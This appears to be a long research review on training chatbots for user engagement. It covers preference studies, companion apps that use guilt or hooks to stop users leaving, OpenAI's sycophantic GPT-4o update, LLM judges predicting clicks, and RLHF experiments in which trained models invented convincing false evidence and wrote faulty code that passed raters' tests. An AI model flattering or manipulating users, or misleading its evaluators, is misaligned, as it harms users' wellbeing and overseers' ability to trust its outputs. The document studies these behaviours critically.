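In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did in their conversations and what they thought of them. In 2023, participants had rated replies from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of these participants, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was the original Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the second with DPO on everyone's pooled 2023 ratings. They trained the third on the same ratings, but it also stored a small set of learned values for each participant so that its replies could adapt to that person. The fourth had no further training, only a description of the participant in its prompt. For half of the participants, it was a larger version of Llama.

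Each participant discussed four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They typed one opening message, saw all four replies and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, choosing which to message first and how much to write to each. Finally, they ranked and rated the models and said the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

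| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with original | Weekly price, compared with original | Behaviour, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | Addressed first more often, and people wrote more |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | No clear difference |
| Original | 22.0% | | | |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | No clear difference |

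The personalised model's odds of being ranked first were 1.7 times those of the original model. People were also more likely to address it first, although that advantage was marginal (p = 0.042). The pooled model's odds of being ranked first were nearly as high, at 1.6 times the original's, but people gave it no more attention than the original. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed the pooled model's improvement in ranking.

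Kirk and colleagues also checked how often two measures picked the same favourite model for a given participant and subject. Ratings and willingness to pay agreed 72.3% of the time. Stated preferences and behaviour agreed only about 30% to 39% of the time, the lowest figures in the comparison. Two random choices among four models would match 25% of the time, so the link between stated preferences and behaviour is weak. Behaviour that followed stated preference in 7% to 19% of cases and was random in the rest would produce the same level of agreement.

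Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Participants were told to talk to each model enough to form an opinion, which makes their behaviour towards the models more similar. Someone may also write more to a model because they haven't made up their mind about it. Free use over several weeks might reflect preference better. But the result does show that a few minutes of behaviour can't reliably identify one person's favourite model.

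The preferences are also somewhat suspect. The two trained models wrote longer replies, and GPT-5.4, acting as judge, scored them 0.50 points higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend rather than a tool). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after adjustment for length, perhaps because flattery is pleasant immediately and any harm comes later.

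### Four weeks with a friendlier model

A 52-minute experiment can't show harms that appear later, but several of the same researchers had already run a longer one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a larger Llama model to produce five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

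In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. Their attachment, however, grew. The sadness they reported each week about conversations ending rose over the month in every group, and rose faster with warmer models. On average, it was 6 points higher with the warm versions. Participants also felt less and less understood, and four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

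Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from psychology between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something even as they like it less and less, as some gamblers do. If that happens with chatbots, a user who comes back every day may be dependent rather than satisfied.

The trial is only an early sign of this. The researchers set the timetable, so they measured feelings about the model and intentions to seek AI companionship, not voluntary return visits. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and missing a pleasant routine is a mild kind of attachment. The finding about ratings is more solid. Warmth's advantage in ratings was nearly three times as large in the first session as it was after twenty, and developers typically train models on judgements of short conversations.

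### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They used GPT-4o to play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, and ended each conversation with a farewell.

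On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. On the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, none did. De Freitas and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the designers' aims matter. That is plausible, but the audit can't establish that anyone trained the models on engagement. The tactics might also come from the dramatic characters the models were playing.

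To measure the tactics' effects, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, presented as coming from a fictional app, and answered questions about it. The neutral reply was slightly colder than in the first experiment.

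| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

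All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and readers judged all five more manipulative. The most effective was promising one more thing, which works like a headline that withholds a fact. People stayed six times as long and sent about 16 times as many messages (the largest increase given in the paper's summary is 14 times). Some of the increase is built into the tactic, because the user has to reply before the companion can say what the one more thing is.

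The extra engagement didn't come from enjoyment. In a replication with 1,160 people, those who had talked for 15 minutes rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at 57 after the hook and 58 after a neutral goodbye. Their curiosity was higher after the hook, at 68 compared with 52. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which the participant had written at least one more message. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied out of politeness.

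The needy and controlling replies made readers much more inclined to abandon the app, but the hook did not. A company that tracked time in the app and surveyed users about leaving would find nothing wrong with the hook. It would have to ask about manipulation to learn that people consider the hook manipulative. However, nobody in these experiments used an app long enough to quit it, and a hook that works once may become less effective after many goodbyes.

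### Writing tools in online discussions

When an assistant helps someone write to other people, the person who engages and the person who judges can be different, unlike in the studies so far. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) studied 680 Americans in groups of five, who held three ten-minute discussions on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one GPT-4o tool: a chat assistant, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

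The tools increased participation by most measures. Comments were longer with all four tools, and with the chat assistant they averaged 29 words instead of 19. The conversation starters spread comments more evenly among group members. People who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies were more convinced afterwards that AI would get them to join online discussions.

Groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters found one another's comments less informative and lower in quality than groups without AI did, and every tool increased dislikes. Møller and colleagues also report that people gave lower ratings to the replies they received, except in groups with ready-made replies. This result is less certain, because in a regression that adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, only the conversation starters clearly lowered these ratings, by 0.29 points on a five-point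 scale. All of these differences are less certain than one might expect with 680 participants, because each condition had only about 27 groups and everyone in a group judged much the same discussion.

It's also unclear how much of the dissatisfaction was with the text itself, because people may mark a comment down simply for suspecting that AI wrote it. In groups with a tool, people suspected 38% to 44% of the other members of using AI, compared with 14% in groups without one. The study didn't train GPT-4o on engagement, but it instructed the model to encourage liking and commenting in both the chat assistant and the ready-made replies. Of those two tools, only the chat assistant lowered the perceived quality of comments, so the kind of help a tool gives seems to matter more than that instruction.

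### Chai's test of conversation length

Chai Research, whose app was among those in the farewell audit, was early to publish results from a live product. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels. The chatbot generated four replies to each message, and the user saw the one that a small reward model scored highest. The reward model learned from users' behaviour, without raters.

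In a 30-day test, the researchers gave different groups of new users versions of a chatbot with different reward models. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The figures are changes from the same chatbot without a reward model.

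| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first version did best on conversation length, where the second showed little benefit, but the second did twice as well as the first on retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points each, so the exact gap is uncertain, but conversation length was clearly a poor predictor of whether users would return. Fewer rejected replies can't explain the difference, because the share of replies that users rejected fell by 8% to 9% in all three versions.

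Reply speed also affects conversation length. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. They treat length and retention as signs that people find a chatbot entertaining, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't ask users about it in the test. The app prompted users to rate some replies, but 84% of those ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they do little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones.

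### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's measures agreed with one another, unlike Chai's, but the company still had to withdraw the update they supported. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

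In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second post, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no figures, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

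Before OpenAI released the update, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also used in training, so the model would be expected to do well on them. Side-by-side choices also measure which answer a user likes at the time, which favours flattery, though they look more independent of the training.

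Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that the update "felt" slightly off. Others worried more about its tone and style, and hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' vague unease against good numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

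OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to block releases over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let volunteers try some models before launch. OpenAI had said in the first post that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but it didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

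These changes are sensible, but one episode is weak evidence for trusting testers over data in general. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The case for the sycophancy evaluation is stronger, because it turns a feeling that something is off into a measurement the company can compare across versions.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta did publish figures for a similar signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model on a mixture of scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered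 at least a million prompts.

The version with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight, and the version with the strongest weight received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores, which came from another reward model, fell by 4% and 16%. The paper's introduction mentions a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score of the version with that gain fell by 16%.

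The strongest version also learned to say "bye" more often. People often send a heart as they leave, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% and then 2.8% as that weight increased. In some conversations, the strongest version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had typed something unclear and showed no sign of leaving. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Unlike the companion apps' tactics, which prolong conversations that users want to end, training on hearts, a different engagement signal, taught a model to end conversations that users might have wanted to continue.

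Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with return visits. A user whose share of hearted replies on the first day is 10 percentage points higher has 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But happy users may both send hearts and come back, without one causing the other. Even if the link were causal, the 28% gain in hearts, from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02% at the same rate. The published results of the live test don't include retention.

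### Annotators as the guide to engagement

Meta's later work relies less on raw behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators judged which replies were more engaging, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the main reward. Users' behaviour was too noisy to use as the main reward, so predictions of whether a user would continue chatting or give a thumbs-up only helped to select training examples.

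The team compared versions in week-long live tests using two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the total activity per person among those who were active at all. Depth can rise because less active users leave. If five people send ten messages each and five others send two each, the average is six, but if the second five stop, it rises to ten. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, so departing users are unlikely to explain the gains in depth. Some of the gain in breadth came from a new ability to generate images rather than from better conversation.

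The human comparisons showed smaller gains. Before the launch, annotators preferred each new version to the last, but only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, compared with the reward model's prediction of 53.6% to 57.6%. Small live tests of three of these versions also suggested improvement, though some of the results were compatible with no change. Engagement and human preference therefore seem to have risen together, though the gain in human preference was much smaller. After the launch, the team compared versions using reward models instead of side-by-side human judgements, so there are no human comparisons for the versions with the largest gains in engagement.

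Other aspects of quality did not decline. The share of replies that a language model classified as breaking a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. Training targeted this problem directly, because annotators had been marking and rewriting such replies.

The twelfth version was the exception among the eight. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from ordinary users, far above the usual range, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation. Emoji use had also jumped, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it.

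## Can language-model judges predict what people engage with?

Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version of its AI characters well above the eleventh, but users talked to the newer version less. Only a live test revealed the mistake. Live tests take time and need an audience, so many developers would rather use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts in place of people. The judge can rely on its general knowledge alone, or developers can first train it on records of what people did.

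### Asking a model and training it

Jung and An tried both approaches on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines from October 2014 onwards. The headlines in each pair shared the same article, image and lead paragraph, and visitors saw one or the other at random. Random guessing would pick the more-clicked headline half the time.

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
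| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked without examples | 62.8% |
| Simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier based on numerical summaries of each headline | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

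The same 8B model went from barely above chance to well ahead of Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Part of its low initial accuracy came from the question it was asked. When asked which headline got the higher click rate, it was right 57.0% of the time. More reasoning didn't help Opus much. With high reasoning effort and a majority vote over five attempts, Opus scored 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, about the same as the better of the two simple classifiers.

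For training, Jung and An used tests from before October 2014. They listed up to eight headlines from one test as options A, B, C and so on, and asked which one readers clicked the most. If headline $j$ got $c_j$ clicks from $n_j$ impressions, its target share is

$$q_j = \frac{c_j/n_j}{\sum_k c_k/n_k},$$

and training minimises $\sum_j q_j \log(q_j/p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that option's letter. For the Batman pair, the targets would be 82% and 18%. For the death-penalty pair they would be 58% and 42%. The model therefore learns to be confident about large differences and cautious about small ones.

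A second version scores each headline alone and fits the click counts directly. It sets the predicted click rate to $\sigma(\alpha + \ell(h))$, where $\ell(h)$ is the headline's score and $\alpha$ is the appeal of the article, which is the same for every headline in the test. A popular subject therefore doesn't raise a headline's score. This version did 0.9 points better than the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

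Training on clicks requires many past tests from a similar audience. The 8B model reached 77.8% accuracy when trained on a random quarter of the training tests, about 1,900. All the data came from visitors to one publisher, Upworthy, over about two years, so the results show how well a model can learn that audience, and another publisher would need its own tests. Memory of the public archive is unlikely to explain the gain, because the 8B model could complete almost none of the headlines from their opening words. Opus may remember some of the headlines, but that could only have helped it.

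### Question marks

In the real clicks, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one, with a correlation of −0.174 between having a question mark and winning. The untrained 8B model was slightly more likely to predict wins for headlines with a question mark (+0.075), but after training on clicks, its correlation was −0.165. In the Batman pair, the losing headline ends with "What gives?", and both the untrained 8B model and Opus chose it.

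Opus did not favour questions in general. Its correlation was −0.072, which has the right sign but is less than half the real size. Jung and An conclude that Opus underrates the penalty by more than its overall accuracy would predict, based on a comparison with a trained classifier that they degraded to the same accuracy. A simpler calculation gives a different answer. If a judge is right 72.1% of the time and its mistakes have nothing to do with question marks, the expected correlation is

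$$(2\times 0.721-1)\times(-0.174)\approx -0.077,$$

which is almost what Opus produced. It may have no particular weakness for questions. The small model clearly does, since random mistakes can shrink a correlation but can't reverse it.

Even a weak judge can get the direction of an effect right when its predictions are averaged over many tests. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* analysed 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Questions lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points, roughly a tenth of a typical headline's rate. GPT-4o mini's predicted rates were also lower for questions, but by only 0.045 points. Adjusting its predictions with real clicks from other tests raised the estimated drop to between 0.056 and 0.079 points, depending on the method.

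### Clear winners and ordinary tests

An accuracy of 86.5% overstates how useful a judge would be to an editor. Jung and An took the most clearly separated pair from each test, and a third of the tests had no pair that differed significantly. Editors have to choose among all the headlines, including nearly equal ones. On 4,407 full sets of about four headlines each, the trained 8B model's top choice was the most-clicked headline 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a random choice.

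Opus was not tested on this harder task. In 2024, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar one, and it picked the winner 38% to 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on clicks picked the winner 46.9% of the time. Today's models would probably beat GPT-4, but no one has yet shown that a prompted model can reliably pick winners from a full set.

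Some of the judges' apparent mistakes come from noise in the click data. Suppose one of four headlines has a true click rate of 1.2%, the other three have 1.0%, and each gets 3,200 impressions. The best headline will have the highest measured click rate only about 59% of the time, so a perfect judge would appear to be wrong in about two out of five tests.

### Invented readers

Researchers often try to make a judge more realistic by having it play several different people, known as personas. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared ten personas with one generic reader. Each persona had an age group, a sex, a favourite platform and a short description. One was a 57-year-old woman on Facebook who clicks emotionally resonant stories. The generic reader was described only as a typical American reader of news on social media in 2014. Each approach produced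 30 scores per headline for how likely the reader was to click.

In 188 Upworthy tests with a clear winner, the generic reader picked the winning headline much more often than the panel did. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the generic reader was right 54.8% of the time and the panel 39.1%. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 61.7% and 42.0%. The gaps were still 11 and 22 points without the tests from the months when Upworthy's randomisation was faulty. These percentages aren't comparable with the 46.1% for full sets, because Maiorano kept only tests whose winner clearly beat every other headline.

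Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in tools that simulate readers, did not isolate the cause. One possible cause is the descriptions, because five of the ten say that the person distrusts or is tired of hype, tricks, clickbait or viral formats. A model that follows these descriptions would give lower ratings to headlines that real readers say they dislike but click anyway. Running the panel again without those remarks would test this explanation.

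The panel picked the best Reddit title 40.3% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the generic reader. The outcome was the share of votes that were upvotes, which is closer to approval than to a click, so a persona's stated tastes might be more relevant. But neither approach ranked the full lists of titles better than chance, and the titles had appeared at different times to different people.

Giving personas real data may help, but the benefit could come from the data rather than the personas. Jung and An had Sonnet write eight personas from the winners of past headline tests, gave each persona solved examples, and fitted the personas' weights to real clicks. This mixture scored 71.0% on 600 pairs, about the same as the 71.2% Sonnet scored on the full set with examples but no personas. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues (2026)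 build personas from months of anonymised user activity and find that quality depends on how closely that activity matches the product under test.

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) went further and based every simulated customer on a real one. It compared the simulation with 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer, using 1,000 simulated customers per test. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. Always predicting that the new version would do better would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation also leaned towards positive predictions. The real effects were so small that two runs of the same live test would agree on direction only about 69% of the time. With 67 tests, the 70% also has a standard error of 6 points, so it is weak evidence that the simulation could predict the results of individual tests.

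The simulated effects were also far too large. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) points out that a person can want a product and still ignore its advertisement out of habit or inattention. A model playing an interested shopper is therefore likely to click too readily. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by comparing simulated with real activity before each test began, which cut the squared error about 77-fold in 16 tests. Such a correction mainly shrinks the predictions, so it makes their size more realistic but would seldom change which version is predicted to do better.

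### News, watch time and likes

Training on behaviour has a smaller advantage for some other kinds of engagement. Jung and An repeated their comparison on news articles that MSN readers clicked, on videos that users of the Chinese app Kuaishou watched for longer than about 18 seconds, and on videos with many or few likes per view.

| What the judge had to pick | Chance | Sonnet, asked | 8B model, trained |
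|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked article, from up to five headlines | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, with the reader's recent clicks | 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Longer-watched of two videos, from captions | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| The same, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Whether a video had many or few likes, from its title | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| The same, with a description of four frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

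For news, knowing what the reader had clicked before improved both models' predictions by about nine points, and training added nothing measurable beyond that. Personal interests probably matter more here because these readers were choosing between subjects, whereas an Upworthy test compares different wordings for one article across many readers. Watch time was almost impossible to predict from captions, probably because people decide whether to keep watching based on the video itself.

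Likes were the exception, but video length may explain part of that result. A model given only each video's length scored 68.6%, close to the trained model's score from titles. The trained model's advantage with frame descriptions is more convincing. On 200 new videos, it scored 78% and Sonnet scored 58%. Except for the watch-time pairs, the data also reflect the platform's choices about which videos to show to whom, so a model trained on them may partly learn how the recommendation system behaves.

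### Answers written to win votes

What a language-model judge treats as engaging also shows in what a model writes when asked to be engaging. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked answers by votes only against other answers to the same question, so that a question's popularity would not affect the ranking, and divided them into four levels. For 900 questions, they took a real answer from each level and had four language models write answers aimed at the same levels, from bottom-ranked to viral.

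DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored every answer on three qualities: logic (claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readable, striking or quotable wording). Its total scores for each quality correlated at 0.87 or more with human scores on a sample of 100 questions. For subjective questions, the three qualities had the following correlations with the levels. The right-hand column covers answers that DeepSeek wrote.

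| Quality | With votes on real answers | With the level requested from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Affect | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.54 |

When asked for a more popular answer, DeepSeek increased emotion, expression and logic, and it increased logic the most. Votes on real answers rose modestly with expression and fell slightly with logic. Zhang and colleagues also say that real voters reward emotion, but a correlation of 0.06 is very weak support. The mismatch between DeepSeek and voters over logic is much clearer, and it was similar for objective questions.

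They next trained a predictor to recognise the requested level of an AI answer from its scores. Its rankings of AI answers had a correlation of 0.947 with the requested levels. On real answers, the correlation with votes was −0.073, and the predictor picked the most popular of four answers 25.4% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. A model's standard for engaging writing can therefore be highly consistent and still fail to predict votes. A predictor trained on real votes ranked AI answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.759, probably because the models raise all three qualities together, so almost any rule that rewards expression puts their answers in the right order.

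Prompting models to judge the real answers directly worked little better. The correlation between their rankings and votes was 0.18 for Claude, about zero for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT. A predictor trained on real votes reached 0.36. Even an ideal judge of the text would have a correlation well below 1, because votes also depend on who wrote an answer, when they posted it and how prominently the site displayed it.

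### Cutting the explanations

Zhang and colleagues used their diagnosis to revise the AI answers with a method they call Ontology-Masked Reasoning Autoencoding. A model first marks passages that explain too much, such as numbered steps, explicit transitions and sentences that spell out how the evidence supports a claim. It then hides those passages and writes replacements that keep the answer's position and facts. The method ends with a check for remaining over-explanation.

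Across the four models, the revision brought the answers' scores 54.4% closer to those of real answers. This is partly because DeepSeek-V3.2 both identified the passages to replace and scored the results. Some of the change also came from shortening the answers. DeepSeek's revised answers were 29% shorter than its originals, and asking it for shorter answers closed 34% of the gap, compared with 75% for the full method. In checks on 200 answers, judges from three other model families found that the rewriting had made unsupported additions to about 7% of them.

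Zhang and colleagues showed pairs of answers to 100 university students. Each pair had an AI answer and a real answer to the same question. The students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse. The table gives the share of pairs in which most students chose the AI answer.

| AI answer | Looked more human | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.7% | 60.4% |
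| Written after seeing a real answer | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Revised to explain less | 31.1% | 67.4% |

Although nearly all the plain AI answers looked artificial, they beat the human answers on this question. The revised answers may be better still, but the seven-point difference could easily be chance, since each figure comes from little more than 130 pairs and the students never compared the two kinds of AI answer directly.

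These results show which answers the students thought they would "prefer to like or endorse", not which would get more votes, because nobody posted the answers. The interface also hid the author, date and existing votes, which made the comparison of the writing fairer but removed much of what affects votes on a real site. The students saw two answers side by side and had a reason to read both, whereas someone scrolling through a thread may never reach the second. Readers might also vote against an answer because they recognised it as artificial.

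The students' preference for the plain AI answers also fits poorly with the theory behind the revision, since those answers contained the explicit reasoning that real votes don't reward. Perhaps people value a complete explanation when asked to compare two answers, but vote for a memorable line when browsing. If so, training a model on comparisons like these would move it towards fuller explanations, while training on votes would favour sharper phrasing.

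### What a judge can replace

For headlines like Upworthy's, a judge trained on clicks can partly replace a live test. A newsroom with twelve drafts could use it to choose four for testing, where an occasional mistake does little harm. A publisher with no past tests could prompt a strong model to choose instead, though less accurately. Asking the model to simulate a single generic reader seems safer than asking it to simulate an invented panel.

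Ye and colleagues combine a judge's predictions with clicks from real visitors. Their algorithm treats a prediction as a small amount of earlier data, so a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 1,000 impressions with 10 clicks. It then shows visitors the headlines that could still turn out to be best, and real clicks gradually outweigh the prediction. In simulations based on Upworthy's results, this got 8% to 9% more clicks than a standard A/B test when there were few impressions, and 4% to 5% more when there were many. The trained model alone did about as well with few impressions but fell behind with many, because real clicks did not correct its errors. Replacing a live test with a judge is therefore safest when the article would be stale before the test could finish.

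Using a judge as the reward for training a writing model is riskier. An error that affects all versions equally cancels out, but a bias towards questions would favour some headlines over others, and a writing model could learn to exploit it. A judge trained on clicks avoids that error, but Jung and An's test used only headlines written by people. The judge's accuracy could fall on headlines from a model trained to raise its scores, as happened with ByteDance's suggested questions. El and Zou's gains with simulated audiences need the same caution, because one prompted model supplied all the votes.

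Better click prediction also doesn't let a judge replace readers' opinions. Jung and An didn't survey anyone, and they warn that their model could be used to optimise clickbait. Even if a judge predicted every click correctly, an editor would still have to ask readers whether the article was what the headline had led them to expect.

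## What human raters miss and what sways them

Human raters make mistakes too. They may approve a false statement because they don't have time to check it, or prefer an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or flattering. If raters prefer a model's output for these reasons, their preferences are no better a guide to quality than clicks.

### Wrong answers that people approved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described earlier, trains a model using a reward model that stands in for human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model right more often or only more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both tasks have known correct answers.

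For the questions, the experiments used two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and the specific one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people who check code tend to write a few simple tests.

People then judged answers to 250 questions and 250 programming problems from the models before and after training. The 35 question raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the story and earned twice as much for a correct judgement. But they had only three minutes per question, and the average story takes about 15 minutes to read. Ten computing students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

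| Training | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters approved | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. With the specific reward, raters became less accurate than chance. They took no less care than before, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's faulty programs could pass every test a rater wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first.

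The raters did not lack ability either. The benchmark's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who read the stories without a time limit, so several readers with more time found what a single hurried reader missed.

Later work casts doubt on how the models became so misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens (fragments of text). By GPT-4o's estimate, that left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was given no story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The training code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

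Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with a newer model that reasoned before answering. They gave both this model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two versions. Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents.

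The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but the raters still approved most of the wrong answers even though they had the full text of the story. And a reward that doesn't depend on the source is less strange for headlines and advertisements than for reading comprehension. Readers haven't seen the article when they click on a headline, and the people who preferred a trained model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time hadn't seen the product descriptions.

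### Flattery

A rater with plenty of time can still be a poor judge of advice about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Half had a version that took their side.

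Those people came away about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

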